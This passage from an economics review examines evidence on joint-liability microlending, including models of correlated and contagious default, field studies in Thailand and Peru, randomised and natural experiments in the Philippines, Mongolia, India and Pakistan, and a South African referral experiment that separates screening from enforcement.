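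In Stiglitz's model, a fixed r does not prevent gambling when correlation is high. Correlation saves both safe and gambling pairs some guarantee payments, so its effect depends on which saves more. In the project-choice example, it saves a gambling woman up to 100 pesos and a safe one up to 36. Holding r fixed therefore only raises the correlation at which borrowers return to gambling, from about 0.64 to about 0.80.

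Ahlin and Townsend get the opposite result by assuming that pairs with safe projects end up with one success and one failure at least as often as pairs with risky ones. This holds if safe projects succeed half the time and risky ones three times in ten, but not if safe projects nearly always succeed. They also assume that borrowers dislike risk. In the example, a successful woman who has to pay for her partner is left with 418 pesos from a safe project and 1,098 from a risky one. She would feel the loss of 400 pesos more in the first case, so escaping the guarantee adds more to the safe project's appeal.

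Correlation between borrowers' outcomes can also make individual lending more effective. If neighbours usually succeed and fail together, a woman who fails while her neighbour succeeds has probably been careless. Ahlin and Townsend (2004), in *Selection into and across Credit Contracts*, describe individual loans as a way for a lender to compare borrowers in this way, and group loans as a way to encourage agreements between them. The comparison would not work if borrowers could secretly agree to be careless together.

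### When one default causes another

Partners can also fail together because one partner's failure causes the other's. A trader who goes bankrupt may leave unpaid bills with another member of her borrowing group. Jasso-Fuentes, Quintos and Yang (2025), in *Group Survival Probability under Contagion in Microlending*, study how such contagion affects the best group size.

In the simplest version of their model, every member has the same chance of failing on her own, independently of the others. Each member who fails this way then has a fixed chance of bringing down each of the others. Leaving aside the group leader, whom the model treats separately, the group defaults only if every member does. Suppose that each member has a 10% chance of failing on her own. The formula then gives these probabilities of group default:

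| Members | No contagion | Each failure has a 50% chance of bringing down each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 6% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 5% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 8% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 32% |

A larger group is always safer unless there is contagion, in which case extra members can help at first by making it less likely that everyone will fail. But a large group almost always contains several members who fail on their own, and each of the others has to escape contagion from all of them. Jasso-Fuentes and colleagues prove that with any contagion, default becomes certain as the group grows, so the best size is finite. They also show that two members are safer than one only if the chance of contagion is below one half.

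When the risk comes from a common cause, by contrast, adding members neither protects the lender nor increases the risk. Suppose that half the time a single event, such as the weather, decides everyone's result, and that otherwise members succeed or fail independently. Then ρ = 0.5, and all the members fail together about 5% of the time, whether there are 5 of them or 50.

The contagion model probably understates the risk of large groups in one way and overstates it in another. It treats a group of ten as sound if one member survives, even though she would owe all ten loans. But it also assumes that a failing member is as likely to bring down each partner in a group of 50 as in a group of five, while a bankrupt trader probably owes money to only a few people. The model also leaves out chains, in which a member brought down by one partner brings down another. The defaults in Kolar spread through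 borrowers' decisions about whether to pay, not through failed businesses.

### Relatives and shared incomes in Thailand

Ahlin and Townsend tested their predictions with a May 1997 survey of 262 groups that borrowed from the Bank for Agriculture and Agricultural Cooperatives. Groups had 5 to 37 members, and in the average group nearly 60% of members had a close relative in the group. Each group's leader reported whether the bank had ever raised the group's interest rate as a penalty for late payment, and 27% said it had. The analysis covers the 219 groups with complete data.

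The researchers measured cooperation by asking whether members had helped each other with money or free labour, or had bought supplies, transported crops or sold them together. They measured how closely incomes moved together by the chance that two people from the same village would name the same year, out of the past five, as their worst for income. Groups with more relatives, and groups whose unrelated members shared more, had worse repayment records. Repayment was better in villages where incomes moved together and, as noted earlier, where defaulters faced penalties beyond the lender's own.

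Hoang (2025), in *Joint-liability lending*, reanalysed the same survey with a substantially different sample and variables, but these four relationships had the same signs. The following figures, calculated from Hoang's estimates, indicate the effect of raising each characteristic by one standard deviation in a group that would otherwise have a 74% chance of never having paid a penalty rate.

| Characteristic | Increase | Chance of a clean record |
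|---|---|---|
| Members who are relatives | 36 percentage points | Falls to 56% |
| Sharing among unrelated members | 1.4 more of the five activities | Falls to 46% |
| Chance that two villagers had the same worst year | 16 percentage points | Rises to 82% |
| Village loans with penalties beyond the lender | 11 percentage points | Rises to 84% |

These differences are large, but their cause isn't established. Groups chose their own members, and their records covered their whole history, while the survey measured only recent sharing. Members might also have shared more because one of them had been in trouble. Ahlin and Townsend checked this by excluding the roughly 10% of groups in which someone had ever repaid for a partner, and the result for sharing among unrelated members did not change. They also found that sharing among relatives went with better repayment, but only when they accounted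 for sharing among the other members.

The results for relatives and sharing contradict Stiglitz's prediction about cooperation and fit the models in which partners agree not to punish. But groups that made more farming decisions together had better records, perhaps because members learned from each other or because cooperation improves the choice of projects even if it weakens punishment.

The result for correlated incomes is the weakest of the four, and it is of little use for judging lenders that have to cover their costs. The Thai bank received a subsidy and charged 9% on every loan under 60,000 baht regardless of risk, which is close to the fixed r in the models. A state bank may also be more patient when a whole village has had a bad harvest. If so, a measure based on penalty rates would not capture failures that members shared.

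### Near-random groups in Peru

Karlan (2007) found in *Social Connections and Group Banking* that closer ties between group members improved repayment. FINCA-Peru, a non-profit lender in the Andean town of Ayacucho, put women who wanted a loan on a list and formed a group once the list had 30 names, usually within a week or two. Members therefore did not choose each other, and some groups happened to contain more neighbours than others.

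As women left, the remaining members often invited friends to replace them. Karlan excluded these replacements and studied the first loans of 616 members who had joined without an invitation from the group. On average, 22.4% of a woman's original groupmates lived within ten minutes' walk of her, compared with 21.1% of all borrowers in the sample. This small difference suggests that the lender formed the groups without regard to where people lived.

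About 20% of the 616 women defaulted on some of their first loan. A woman with 32% of her original groupmates living within ten minutes' walk (the 75th percentile) was 7.2 percentage points less likely to default than one with 6% (the 25th percentile). Karlan also scored each woman's culture from indigenous to Western by her language, dress and hairstyle. A woman who had the same score as 28% of her groupmates was 3.9 percentage points less likely to default than one who had the same score as 8%.

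Because the women did not choose their partners, better screening cannot explain these differences. Neighbours may have monitored a borrower more easily, put more pressure on her, or cared more about her. Among women who defaulted, those with more neighbours in the group were more likely to stay in the programme, so neighbours' influence was not only punitive. The lender also reported cases where members vouched for someone who had fallen behind. Karlan concludes that partners could distinguish women who had suffered bad luck from those who had refused to pay.

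### Why some lenders keep relatives apart

Ahlin and Townsend suggest that the two studies may have observed different ranges of the same relationship. A few more ties helped the Peruvian groups, which started with few, but additional ties may have harmed the Thai groups, which were already full of relatives. They admit their models do not predict such a pattern.

The studies also measured different kinds of ties. A neighbour can see whether a shop is open without being close to its owner, while a sister may know everything about the business and still refuse to punish a default. In one version of the Thai analysis, groups with more members from the same village had better repayment records, which agrees with the results from Peru. Living close together may mainly help partners get information, while kinship may mainly make them reluctant to act on it.

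Another difference is who lost money when a borrower defaulted, since collusion against a lender is more attractive when the lender bears the loss. FINCA always recovered its loans to the Peruvian groups. The women also borrowed from a pool of their own savings, which bore all the losses, so they would have paid for any leniency towards one another themselves. In Thailand, leniency towards a cousin could delay payments to a state bank, and the group might only have to pay a higher interest rate.

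Some lenders do not let close relatives guarantee each other. Grameen has kept them out of the same group of five, and official Indian guidelines for joint liability groups say a group should not include more than one person from the same family. Several possible reasons for such a rule follow from the models. Two women from one household may depend on the same field or shop, so that ρ is close to 1. Even if they run separate businesses, they may keep their money together, so one woman's guarantee adds nothing to the other's promise to pay. They can also easily agree to default, and neither is likely to shun the other for it. A rule against relatives also makes it harder for one person to take out a second loan in a relative's name.

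The evidence for the rule is only indirect. Karlan cites a study by Sharma and Zeller in which Bangladeshi groups with more family ties defaulted more, as in Thailand. But in La Ferrara's research in Ghana, people punished a defaulter's relatives as well as the defaulter, and this threat made borrowers more likely to repay in the short run. Neither study compares groups under the rule with similar groups that were free to include relatives. The lender may lose little by applying the rule, since relatives in different groups of the same centre can still watch each other at the weekly meeting without guaranteeing each other's loans.

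## Trials and natural experiments comparing joint with individual liability

In theory, joint liability can raise or lower repayment, depending on the model's assumptions. To test its effect in practice, researchers need to compare borrowers who are alike except for the liability clause in their contracts. Green Bank in the Philippines and XacBank in Mongolia chose at random which borrowers would guarantee one another's loans. Two lenders in India and Pakistan moved all their borrowers from individual to joint liability, and researchers compared borrowers who had already moved with those still repaying an individual-liability loan. The randomised trials found no clear difference in default, but borrowers in India and Pakistan missed fewer payments once they were jointly liable.

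### Green Bank drops the clause

In August 2004, Green Bank converted 11 lending centres on the island of Leyte from joint to individual liability, so their members no longer had to answer for one another's loans. It converted 24 more in November and another 45 in May 2005. Giné and Karlan chose these 80 centres at random from the 169 on the island, and the other 89 kept joint liability. The bank went in stages so it could check that default was not rising sharply before it converted the rest.

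The change surprised members. No centre asked to keep the old rules, and the researchers often saw members clap at the announcement. Because the bank did not mention an experiment, members had no reason to think that it would restore the clause if they missed payments. The interest rate, weekly meetings and prospect of larger loans stayed the same. The bank made only one other change, moving the savings shared by each group and centre into members' own accounts.

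This surprise separates the effect of peer screening from those of monitoring and enforcement. The 3,285 existing members had joined under joint liability, so any screening that it encouraged had already happened. More of these women should default after conversion if joint liability had also worked by making partners watch and press one another, but not if it had worked only through the choice of partners. The results below cover their loans until May 2007, almost three years after the first conversions.

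| Measure of repayment | Average | Change under individual liability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly instalments missed | 7.5% | +0.5 points | −2.2 to +3.2 |
| Share of the loan unpaid at its due date | 0.2% | −0.1 points | −0.3 to +0.1 |
| Loans with anything unpaid at the due date | 4.5% | +0.8 points | −1.6 to +3.2 |
| Loans with anything unpaid 30 days later | 3.1% | +1.1 points | −1.1 to +3.3 |

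Removing the joint-liability clause cost the bank almost no money. In the 2009 version of their paper, Giné and Karlan estimated that the unpaid share changed by −0.034 percentage points, plus or minus 0.047. The published estimate is −0.1 points, plus or minus 0.2. Both estimates make an increase of more than about 0.1 points unlikely.

The trial is less conclusive about how many women fell behind. The data do not rule out an increase of 3.3 percentage points in the last row, which would roughly double the share of loans with something still unpaid after a month. The direction of the estimate in that row is also unclear, because the published article gives it as −1.1 points in the text and +1.1 in the table of results. Most of the women who were late owed very little, so the amounts overdue are much more reassuring than the number of late borrowers.

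Smaller loans could also have hidden a rise in default. After conversion, existing members borrowed about 925 pesos less than they would have otherwise, and the average loan was 6,844 pesos. Credit officers denied restricting loans. They said members now built up savings faster in their own accounts and withdrew them at the end of a loan, which reduced how much they could borrow next time. Giné and Karlan therefore looked separately at loans that women had taken out before the conversion and finished repaying after it. The bank had set the size of these loans under the old rules, and default on them did not change measurably either.

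### What changed inside the converted centres

Members of converted centres did seem to monitor one another a little less. In November 2005, interviewers asked women how many instalments each of their fellow members had missed in the past three months. Their answers were off by an average of about two thirds of an instalment. In converted centres, the error was 0.09 instalments larger among existing members and 0.26 larger among women who had joined recently. The newer members were also worse at predicting who would miss a payment in the next three months.

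But members of converted centres were just as likely to know what business a woman ran, and whether she had missed any payments at all. Some of the loss of knowledge may have occurred because less information reached members, rather than because they made less effort to find things out. Under joint liability, a woman learned of a missed payment when she had to help cover it, and meetings included a discussion of who was behind. The bank dropped that discussion in converted centres, although everyone still paid at the same meeting.

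Partners also gave each other somewhat less financial help. The share of members who had lent to one another outside the programme fell by 4.5 percentage points relative to the other centres, a difference significant only at the 10% level. In villages where the only rival lenders offered joint-liability loans, existing members whose centres had converted were about 6 percentage points more likely to have borrowed from one of those rivals. Giné and Karlan suggest that some women valued the insurance their partners had provided and looked for it elsewhere. The applause at the announcements therefore may not have reflected what every member wanted.

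The average results hide a difference between well-connected and isolated women. Members with few relatives, customers or regular visitors in their centre became more likely to default after conversion, relative to members with many such ties. One explanation is that well-connected women repay to protect their standing whether or not their neighbours are liable for them, while isolated women need the pressure of joint liability. But women whom others trusted enough to lend to or ask for advice did not show the same pattern, so the role of social collateral remains uncertain.

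Conversion helped centres attract more new members and gave them 2.8 more active borrowers on average, compared with a typical size of about 15. By May 2007, 26 converted centres had closed, compared with 37 of the others. Giné and Karlan estimate that individual liability made a centre 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. This effect is large relative to the 37% of all centres that closed, but it is significant only at the 10% level. Total lending did not clearly increase, because smaller loans offset the larger number of borrowers.

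The new members of converted centres may have been better risks than those who joined centres with joint liability. They more often reported having no difficulty making payments over the previous three months. Giné and Karlan infer that some reliable women had avoided joint liability because they expected to pay for others more often than others paid for them. Ghatak's model predicts the opposite, but if partners in Leyte sorted by risk as weakly as Ahlin's Thai borrowers did, joint liability would have offered safe women little or no discount.

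This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference is again significant only at the 10% level and may partly reflect the smaller loans that new members of converted centres received, which would have been easier to repay. But loans to existing members had also shrunk, and those women did not report fewer difficulties. The bank's own records do not show new members of converted centres repaying better. These members were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have something unpaid after 30 days, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

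The conversions also shifted some of the discipline from members to staff. Among women who left, fewer had been forced out by other members and more by a credit officer. Officers earned a bonus for high repayment, so they had reason to compensate if members became less strict. But their time diaries do not show them spending more time on converted centres.

### Green Bank enters new villages

The conversions took borrowers by surprise, which a lender cannot keep doing, so they do not show what would happen if it offered individual liability from the start. Green Bank tested this when it expanded into new areas between 2005 and 2007. Its credit officers identified 124 suitable villages, and Giné and Karlan randomly assigned each one to joint liability, individual liability or a phased-in contract, under which members guaranteed one another's first loans but not later ones. All the new centres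 held weekly meetings.

| | Joint liability | Individual liability | Phased-in individual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages assigned | 43 | 41 | 40 |
| Villages where the bank opened a centre | 27 | 23 | 18 |
| Share of the loan unpaid at its due date, compared with joint liability | | −0.5 ± 1.2 points | −0.4 ± 1.2 points |
| Loans with anything unpaid 30 days later, compared with joint liability | | −1.8 ± 2.7 points | −1.5 ± 2.5 points |
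| Officers' weekly time on repayment per centre, compared with joint liability | | +90 ± 71 minutes | +13 ± 79 minutes |

The women in these villages knew the terms before they borrowed, so the comparison covers the combined effects of screening, monitoring and enforcement. Default was no higher without joint liability. The estimates are less precise than those for the amounts unpaid in the converted centres. Default was also more common overall, with 2.3% of the average loan unpaid at its due date.

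The main weakness of this trial is that the bank opened centres in only 68 of the 124 villages. In the others, too few women were interested, or officers worried about default or their own safety. Officers told the researchers that in some places they did not want to lend without guarantors. If they avoided the riskiest villages only when they had no guarantors, the villages they entered with individual liability would be less risky than those they entered with joint liability. Default rates could then look the same even if joint liability reduced default.

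Officers' reluctance seems to have been stronger in the phased-in villages, where the bank was 16.8 percentage points less likely to open a centre than in joint-liability villages. The gap for individual-liability villages was 5.4 points and could easily be due to chance. These differences in entry are less of a problem for deciding what the bank should do, because a contract that staff are unwilling to offer will reach fewer people, whatever its effect on those who borrow.

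Extra work by officers could also have hidden a benefit of joint liability. In the 2009 version, Giné and Karlan say the lack of a difference in default may be due to officers spending more time collecting payments where members were not liable for one another. An officer looked after 10 to 15 centres, so an extra 90 minutes for each would take 15 to 22 hours a week. Joint liability would then be worthwhile even if it did not improve repayment, because officers could use that time to recruit new clients. Giné and Karlan conclude that joint liability was probably the more profitable contract in the new villages.

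But the figure of 90 minutes comes from diaries with only 44 observations, and the phased-in centres do not fit the explanation well, because default there was no higher than under joint liability even though officers spent little or no extra time. Default also stayed low in the converted centres on Leyte without extra time from officers. Women in both places had first borrowed under joint liability, so perhaps officers needed to do more only where partners had never screened one another.

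### Loans to women in rural Mongolia

A trial in Mongolia measured how joint liability affected borrowers, rather than the lender as in Green Bank's trials. *Group Lending or Individual Lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) describes the trial, which took place in 40 villages with XacBank, one of the country's main banks. Bank staff held information sessions in early 2008, and women who were interested in loans formed provisional groups of about 7 to 15. The researchers then randomly assigned each village to joint-liability loans, individual loans or no loans. They interviewed 1,148 women before lending began and again 18 months later.

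The women's households earned about $955 a year on average, compared with $2,610 for rural Mongolian households in general. Mongolia is so thinly populated that visiting small borrowers is expensive. Neither kind of loan required public repayment meetings. Borrowers who repaid could take another loan at a lower interest rate.

Repayment did not differ significantly between the two kinds of loan, but other outcomes for the women seemed to. In villages with joint-liability loans, the likelihood of owning a business rose by "ten per cent more than in control villages", and families ate more fruit, vegetables and dairy products. Women offered individual loans had no significant gain in either. The published paper, *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015), confirms the gains in female entrepreneurship and food consumption under joint liability, but finds no increase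 in household income or total working hours.

Finding a significant effect for one type of loan but not the other does not show that the two effects differ, especially with only 40 villages to compare. Individual loans also showed some signs of benefit. Women with little education consumed more, and over time women in the villages with individual loans became more likely to start a business with their husbands.

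Attanasio and colleagues think that joint liability may have kept borrowers from spending loans outside their businesses. They point out that women with joint-liability loans gave less money to family and friends than before, while women with individual loans gave more. A woman may find it easier to refuse such requests when her partners depend on her repayments. But borrowers in both sets of villages spent about half of the credit on household purposes, often large appliances, so partners can't have been very strict about keeping the money in the business.

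Joint liability may instead have encouraged women to start businesses because partners insured each other against failure, rather than because they imposed discipline. VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers* describes a model in which people choose between borrowing for a risky project and staying with a safe one. In the model, fewer people borrow as the project becomes riskier, but the decline is smaller under joint liability because partners will help if the project fails. Survey data from the Mongolian trial fit this prediction.

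Attanasio and colleagues present their trial as varying only the loan contract. Giné and Karlan disagree, because borrowers with individual loans had to provide collateral and repay at the bank's branch. The collateral would have given those women a separate reason to repay. The trial therefore compares two complete loan products, and the similar repayment rates do not show what would happen if XacBank removed only the guarantee from its joint-liability loans.

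### From individual to joint liability in Ahmedabad

Saath, a charity that lends to people in the slums of the Indian city of Ahmedabad, made the opposite change to Green Bank. From November 2007, it stopped offering individual loans, and borrowers who finished one could get a new loan only by joining a group with joint liability. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2012) uses the fact that individual loans ended at different times, so in any given month some clients already had joint-liability loans while others were still repaying individual ones. This let the researchers compare the same person's record under both contracts and use the clients who had not yet switched to allow for changes that affected everyone, such as a bad month for trade.

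"Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance: Evidence from a Natural Experiment" (Carpena et al., 2013) found that borrowers from Saath, a microfinance program in India, were 11% less likely to miss a monthly instalment under joint liability than under individual liability. Saath also required every borrower to save 100 rupees a month under either type of loan, and borrowers were 20% less likely to miss these deposits under joint liability. This suggests that joint liability affected borrowers' financial habits more generally, although borrowers who remembered the loan instalment may simply have made the deposit at the same time.

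Saath also made loans larger and, according to Giné and Karlan, changed the interest rate, instalment size and payment method. Individual borrowers had dealt directly with the loan officer, whereas each group's leader collected payments from its members. Carpena and colleagues argue that their estimates may understate the benefit of the new lending model. But larger loans also gave borrowers more reason to stay in good standing, which could have improved repayment even without joint liability.

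The comparison includes only people who repaid an individual loan and then took a joint-liability one. It leaves out anyone who could not find partners or did not want to guarantee other people's debts, so the results do not show how the switch affected Saath's clients as a whole.

### The same switch in Lahore

Akhuwat, a lender in Pakistan, switched from individual to joint liability without changing the size, length or repayment schedule of its loans, which makes the switch easier to interpret. Mahmud (2015), in *Repaying Microcredit Loans*, studied 14 of its branches in Lahore, using loans issued between July 2010 and June 2013. Akhuwat announced in February 2011 that all new loans would carry joint liability, but let existing individual loans run to the end. It did not introduce group meetings because it thought calling traders away from their shops would reduce their income. Mahmud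 found that a borrower's chance of missing a monthly instalment on a joint-liability loan was about 0.6 times what it had been on an individual one.

Like Carpena and colleagues, Mahmud followed only people who borrowed under both contracts. They had all managed to form groups, so a change in who borrowed from Akhuwat cannot explain the improvement. It must come either from something that happened once they had the new loans, such as pressure or help from partners, or from more experience of borrowing. The result held when Mahmud controlled for the number of previous loans and the stage each loan had reached.

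Mahmud also investigated which groups did best. Borrowers with many months left on their individual loans had more time to find partners. They were more likely to partner with people they already knew and met every week, and they missed fewer payments afterwards. Sharing a caste or a history of helping each other financially did not seem to matter. In the published version, Mahmud (2020) uses the months remaining to estimate the effect of partners' existing ties and concludes that these ties may explain why joint liability worked.

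That conclusion follows only if the extra months affected repayment solely through the choice of partners. Borrowers with more time also joined groups later, when Akhuwat's staff had more practice with the new rules and other borrowers could explain how the groups worked, and either difference may have affected repayment.

### How far the results really conflict

The Philippine and South Asian results can be compared roughly by applying the South Asian effects to Green Bank, whose members missed 7.5% of their weekly instalments. If joint liability reduced missed instalments by 11%, as in Ahmedabad, removing it would raise that figure to about 8.4%, an increase too small for the conversion trial to detect. If joint liability reduced them by 40%, as in Lahore, removing it would raise the figure to 12.5%, which is well outside the trial's confidence interval. The same calculation for the new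 villages leads to the same conclusion. The Philippine trials are therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one in Ahmedabad, but not with one as large as Mahmud found in Lahore.

The studies also differ in what they compare:

| Lender | How liability varied | Whose repayment the researchers compared | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank, existing centres | Random switch to individual liability | Members who had joined under joint liability, and later joiners | Shared savings; smaller later loans |
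| Green Bank, new villages | Random from the start | All borrowers in the villages the bank entered | Which villages the bank entered; officers' time |
| XacBank | Random from the start | Women offered each type of loan | Collateral; place of repayment |
| Saath | Switch to joint liability | People who borrowed under both contracts | Loan size, interest, instalments and method of payment |
| Akhuwat | Switch to joint liability | People who borrowed under both contracts | An individual guarantor before the switch |

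Mahmud points out that Saath's clients missed 49% of payments on their first individual loans, and suspects that something was wrong with the organisation at the time. A lender in that position can improve a lot just by paying more attention to collection, and it is likely to do so when it introduces a new kind of loan. If the 11% reduction is proportional, it would lower a rate of 49% only to about 44%.

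Green Bank had little default to reduce, which limited what joint liability could have achieved there. But this does not explain the result of the conversions, because default could still have risen once the joint-liability clause was removed. Besley and Coate's model also suggests the opposite pattern, with joint liability working best for lenders that already collect most of their loans. However, the model deals with borrowers who refuse to pay at all, and a missed instalment is often only a delay.

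Removing joint liability may not simply reverse the effects of introducing it. Carpena and colleagues suggest that Green Bank's members kept monitoring each other and repaying out of habit after the joint-liability clause was removed. Mahmud reports a related objection from the economist Abhijit Banerjee, that members who had passed their partners' screening were probably reliable under any contract. Mahmud answers that a loss of monitoring should still have affected their repayment. The length of the trial also counts against habit as a full explanation, since a woman who borrowed continuously would have taken about nine loans by the end.

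Under their old contracts, neither Saath nor Akhuwat lent on purely individual terms. Saath required two guarantors, who could not borrow until the loan was repaid. Akhuwat required one guarantor on the same condition, and it switched to joint liability because guarantors complained about having to wait. These guarantors lost access to credit if the borrower fell behind, the kind of penalty joint liability imposes on partners. The switches therefore show the effect of replacing guarantors who were waiting for credit with partners who had their own loans, not the effect of adding a guarantee where none existed.

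Any member of an Akhuwat group could bring the month's payment for everyone, so the lender recorded no missed payment if one borrower made up another's shortfall. Some of the improvement in Lahore may therefore come from partners paying for each other, as in the Lima market games, rather than from borrowers becoming more careful. The lender still benefits, but from insurance among partners rather than from greater discipline. Giné and Karlan mention the same difficulty in the Philippines, where official default also depended on whether other members had helped.

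Green Bank enforced its joint-liability clause loosely, so converting a centre to individual liability may have removed a rule that members did not much fear. Akhuwat expected each group's full payment every month, which gave partners a more immediate reason to act. The Green Bank trials show what happened when a typical lender dropped a lightly enforced clause, but they are weaker evidence about lenders that do stop lending to everyone in a group.

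A laboratory experiment unrelated to lending gives some support to this explanation. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), researchers had teams of a manager and a contestant compete, and fined either the cheat alone or both team members. Joint liability reduced cheating more than individual liability when the fine was high, but the two rules led to similar amounts of cheating when it was low. Borrowers facing a lenient loan officer may likewise take little notice of the liability clause, although partners in a village can influence each other in ways that laboratory players cannot.

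Joint liability may add little when a borrower already has good reasons to repay. Green Bank's members still paid in front of their neighbours each week, and XacBank's individual borrowers had put up collateral. Akhuwat's borrowers did neither before the switch, so joint liability had more room to improve repayment. This explanation fits the three lenders' results, but the lenders also differ in many other ways, so three cases cannot confirm it.

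Some newer studies use laboratory-style experiments in the field instead of changing a lender's real contracts. Dhami, Arshad and al-Nowaihi (2022), in *Psychological and social motivations in microfinance contracts*, used this method to study joint and individual liability, public and private repayment, and the roles of guilt and shame. An AEA RCT Registry entry, *A Lab-in-the Field Experiment on Incentivized Group Leaders in Joint-Liability Group Loans*, describes another experiment, scheduled for November 2024, on joint-liability groups in which one borrower has different terms from the rest.

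## Experiments that separate what peers know from the pressure they apply

Comparing joint with individual liability cannot show which mechanism affects repayment. If default falls after a lender adds joint liability, borrowers may have chosen better partners, watched them more closely or pressed them harder to repay. If default stays the same, joint liability may have had no effect, or its good and bad effects may have cancelled out. Green Bank's surprise conversions to individual liability held existing members' choice of partners fixed, but default hardly changed, so they showed little about how the mechanisms compare.

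The difference matters for loan design. If borrowers are good at choosing partners but poor at making them pay, a lender could require guarantees on the first loan only and avoid the drawbacks of joint liability afterwards. If pressure is the main reason borrowers repay, the guarantee has to stay in force, though it becomes less useful as courts and debt collection improve. *Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) makes this argument and reports an experiment that measured the two effects separately by paying people to recommend a friend, without using borrowing groups or joint liability.

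### A bonus that changed after the choice

Opportunity Finance South Africa lends to people with steady salaried jobs in the province of KwaZulu-Natal. During the experiment, from February 2008 to July 2009, its loans averaged about 3,500 rand ($400) and typically ran for nine months at 5% interest a month. Borrowers pledged no collateral and were liable only for their own loans. The lender screened applicants using its own credit scores and those of a credit bureau.

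Each client who took out a loan received one referral card to give to a friend, who would get 40 rand if the lender approved her application. The client could earn 100 rand, about 2% of a typical client's monthly income, under one of two conditions that the lender assigned at random. Some clients would earn it if the lender approved the friend's loan, and others only if the friend repaid in full by the due date. Clients in the second group had a reason both to choose a reliable friend and to make sure she repaid.

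To separate these two reasons, the lender changed the terms for some clients after approving their friends' loans. Half of the clients with the approval card learned by phone that they would get a second 100 rand if the friend repaid on time. They had chosen the friend when they had no reward for repayment, but now had a reason to press her to repay. Half of those with the repayment card learned that they would get their 100 rand immediately. They had chosen with repayment in mind, but no longer stood to gain from it. The lender also phoned all the other clients to remind them of their existing terms, so that the call itself would not explain any difference between the groups.

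The design is a grid, with a column for each promise and a row for each set of final terms. Comparing the columns shows whether clients chose better borrowers when they expected a reward for repayment, and comparing the rows shows whether clients improved repayment after choosing.

The lender handed out 4,408 cards. Friends brought in 430 of them, and 245 of these friends got loans. When the researchers analysed the results, 240 of the loans had reached their due date.

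| Bonus promised for | Bonus finally offered for | Reason to choose a reliable friend | Reason to make her pay | Friends who paid a late penalty | Loans written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | No | No | 39% | 16% |
| Repayment | Approval | Yes | No | 52% | 19% |
| Approval | Approval and repayment | No | Yes | 26% | 5% |
| Repayment | Repayment | Yes | Yes | 27% | 9% |

### What the bonus for repayment achieved

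When clients could still earn a bonus for their friends' repayment, the share of loans that the lender wrote off fell by 10.2 percentage points across both columns, with a margin of error of about 8. This is a large effect, but it rests on few write-offs. The percentages imply that the lender wrote off 19 of 111 loans when clients had nothing to gain from repayment, and 9 of 128 when they did. Late penalties and the amount still owed at the due date also fell, so the result does not depend on how the lender decided which loans to write off.

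Clients could not have achieved this simply by passing on the 100 rand bonus, because they received it only after the friend had repaid, and the average improvement in repayment was worth about 500 rand per loan. Bryan and colleagues also compare the effect with that of a direct reward. Another South African lender promised borrowers a lower interest rate on their next loan if they paid on time. Cutting the monthly rate by 3.85 percentage points raised on-time repayment by only about 2.5 points. By a rough extrapolation, a lender would have to make the next loan almost interest-free to match the effect of the 100 rand bonus.

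One possible objection is that the lender's call may have suggested to clients who received their bonus early that the lender no longer cared about repayment. Their friends did have the worst record. However, clients with approval cards received no such message, and the repayment bonus still reduced write-offs among their friends by 10.8 points.

The experiment does not show what clients did. Bryan and colleagues use "enforcement" to cover monitoring, pressure and practical help. A colleague who reminds the borrower on payday and one who threatens to embarrass the borrower at work would look the same in the lender's records. The researchers do not claim that borrowers were better off, because the pressure may have been excessive. The lender was satisfied enough to keep the repayment bonus after the experiment ended.

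### What clients knew about their friends

When clients were promised payment if a friend they referred repaid, the friends they chose did not repay any better. The lender wrote off 4 percentage points more of these friends' loans, with a margin of error of about 8, so the true effect could be anything from a 4-point reduction to a 12-point increase. The data do not rule out a 4-point reduction, which would be valuable given that the lender wrote off about 10% of loans to friends referred with approval cards.

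Clients seem to have tried to choose their referrals well. Bryan and colleagues' estimates imply that relatives made up 32% of referrals under the approval card but 22% under the repayment card. The share of coworkers was higher under the repayment card (69%, compared with 63%), as was the share of fellow churchgoers (9%, compared with 5%). Approaching a coworker about a loan is probably more trouble than approaching a cousin, so clients must have expected something in return.

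If clients made this effort and repayment still did not improve, perhaps they knew nothing useful beyond what the lender had already learned from its credit scores. The lender approved 55% of referred applicants, compared with 23% of walk-in applicants. Clients may have recognised creditworthy friends by the same signs the lender used, or people with good credit scores may simply tend to have friends with good scores.

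The conclusion that clients had no extra knowledge is much less secure than the finding about pressure. The estimates are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a real effect, and 100 rand may have been too little to make people use what they knew. A woman who would have to cover a partner's entire debt has more reason to choose carefully. Her knowledge may also matter more where there is no credit bureau.

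### Choosing a friend who responds to pressure

A client who expects to press her friend may not want the most reliable person she knows. She may prefer someone who will listen to her. Bryan and colleagues call this susceptibility to pressure "malleability" and write a friend's probability of repaying as

θ + σ × e

Here θ is the probability that the friend repays without pressure, e is the amount of pressure the client applies, and σ is how susceptible the friend is to that pressure.

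Suppose a client can refer either a careful colleague or a younger cousin. Left alone, the colleague would repay with probability 0.90 and the cousin with probability 0.80. Pressure from the client would raise these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.95. If she earns a bonus when the loan is repaid, she does better to refer the cousin and press him. If the lender then surprises her by paying the bonus early, she has no reason to press him, and his probability of repaying falls to 0.80. Her choice would look bad, although it was sensible under the terms she expected.

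Differences in how friends respond to pressure can also make people look better at judging reliability than they are. If clients press all their friends, and those with repayment cards have chosen the friends who respond most to pressure, those friends will repay better even if they are no more reliable. Bryan and colleagues therefore measure how well clients choose reliable friends only among clients who had no reason to press them. To measure whether clients also choose friends who respond to pressure, they check whether pressure worked better on friends chosen with repayment in mind.

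Clients did not appear to consider susceptibility to pressure when referring friends. The repayment bonus cut write-offs by 9.6 percentage points among friends referred with repayment cards and by 10.8 points among the others. But the margin of error on the difference between these two effects is about 17 points, so clients may well have considered susceptibility.

This possibility matters for a lender that wants to drop joint liability after the first loan. The benefit will last if partners chose each other for their reliability, but default will rise if they chose people they could pressure and no longer have a reason to do so. This problem does not arise in Ghatak's theory of partner choice, which treats each borrower's risk as fixed. It is also unclear which people respond most to pressure. Someone who always pays may need none, or may be the person who cares most about a friend's opinion.

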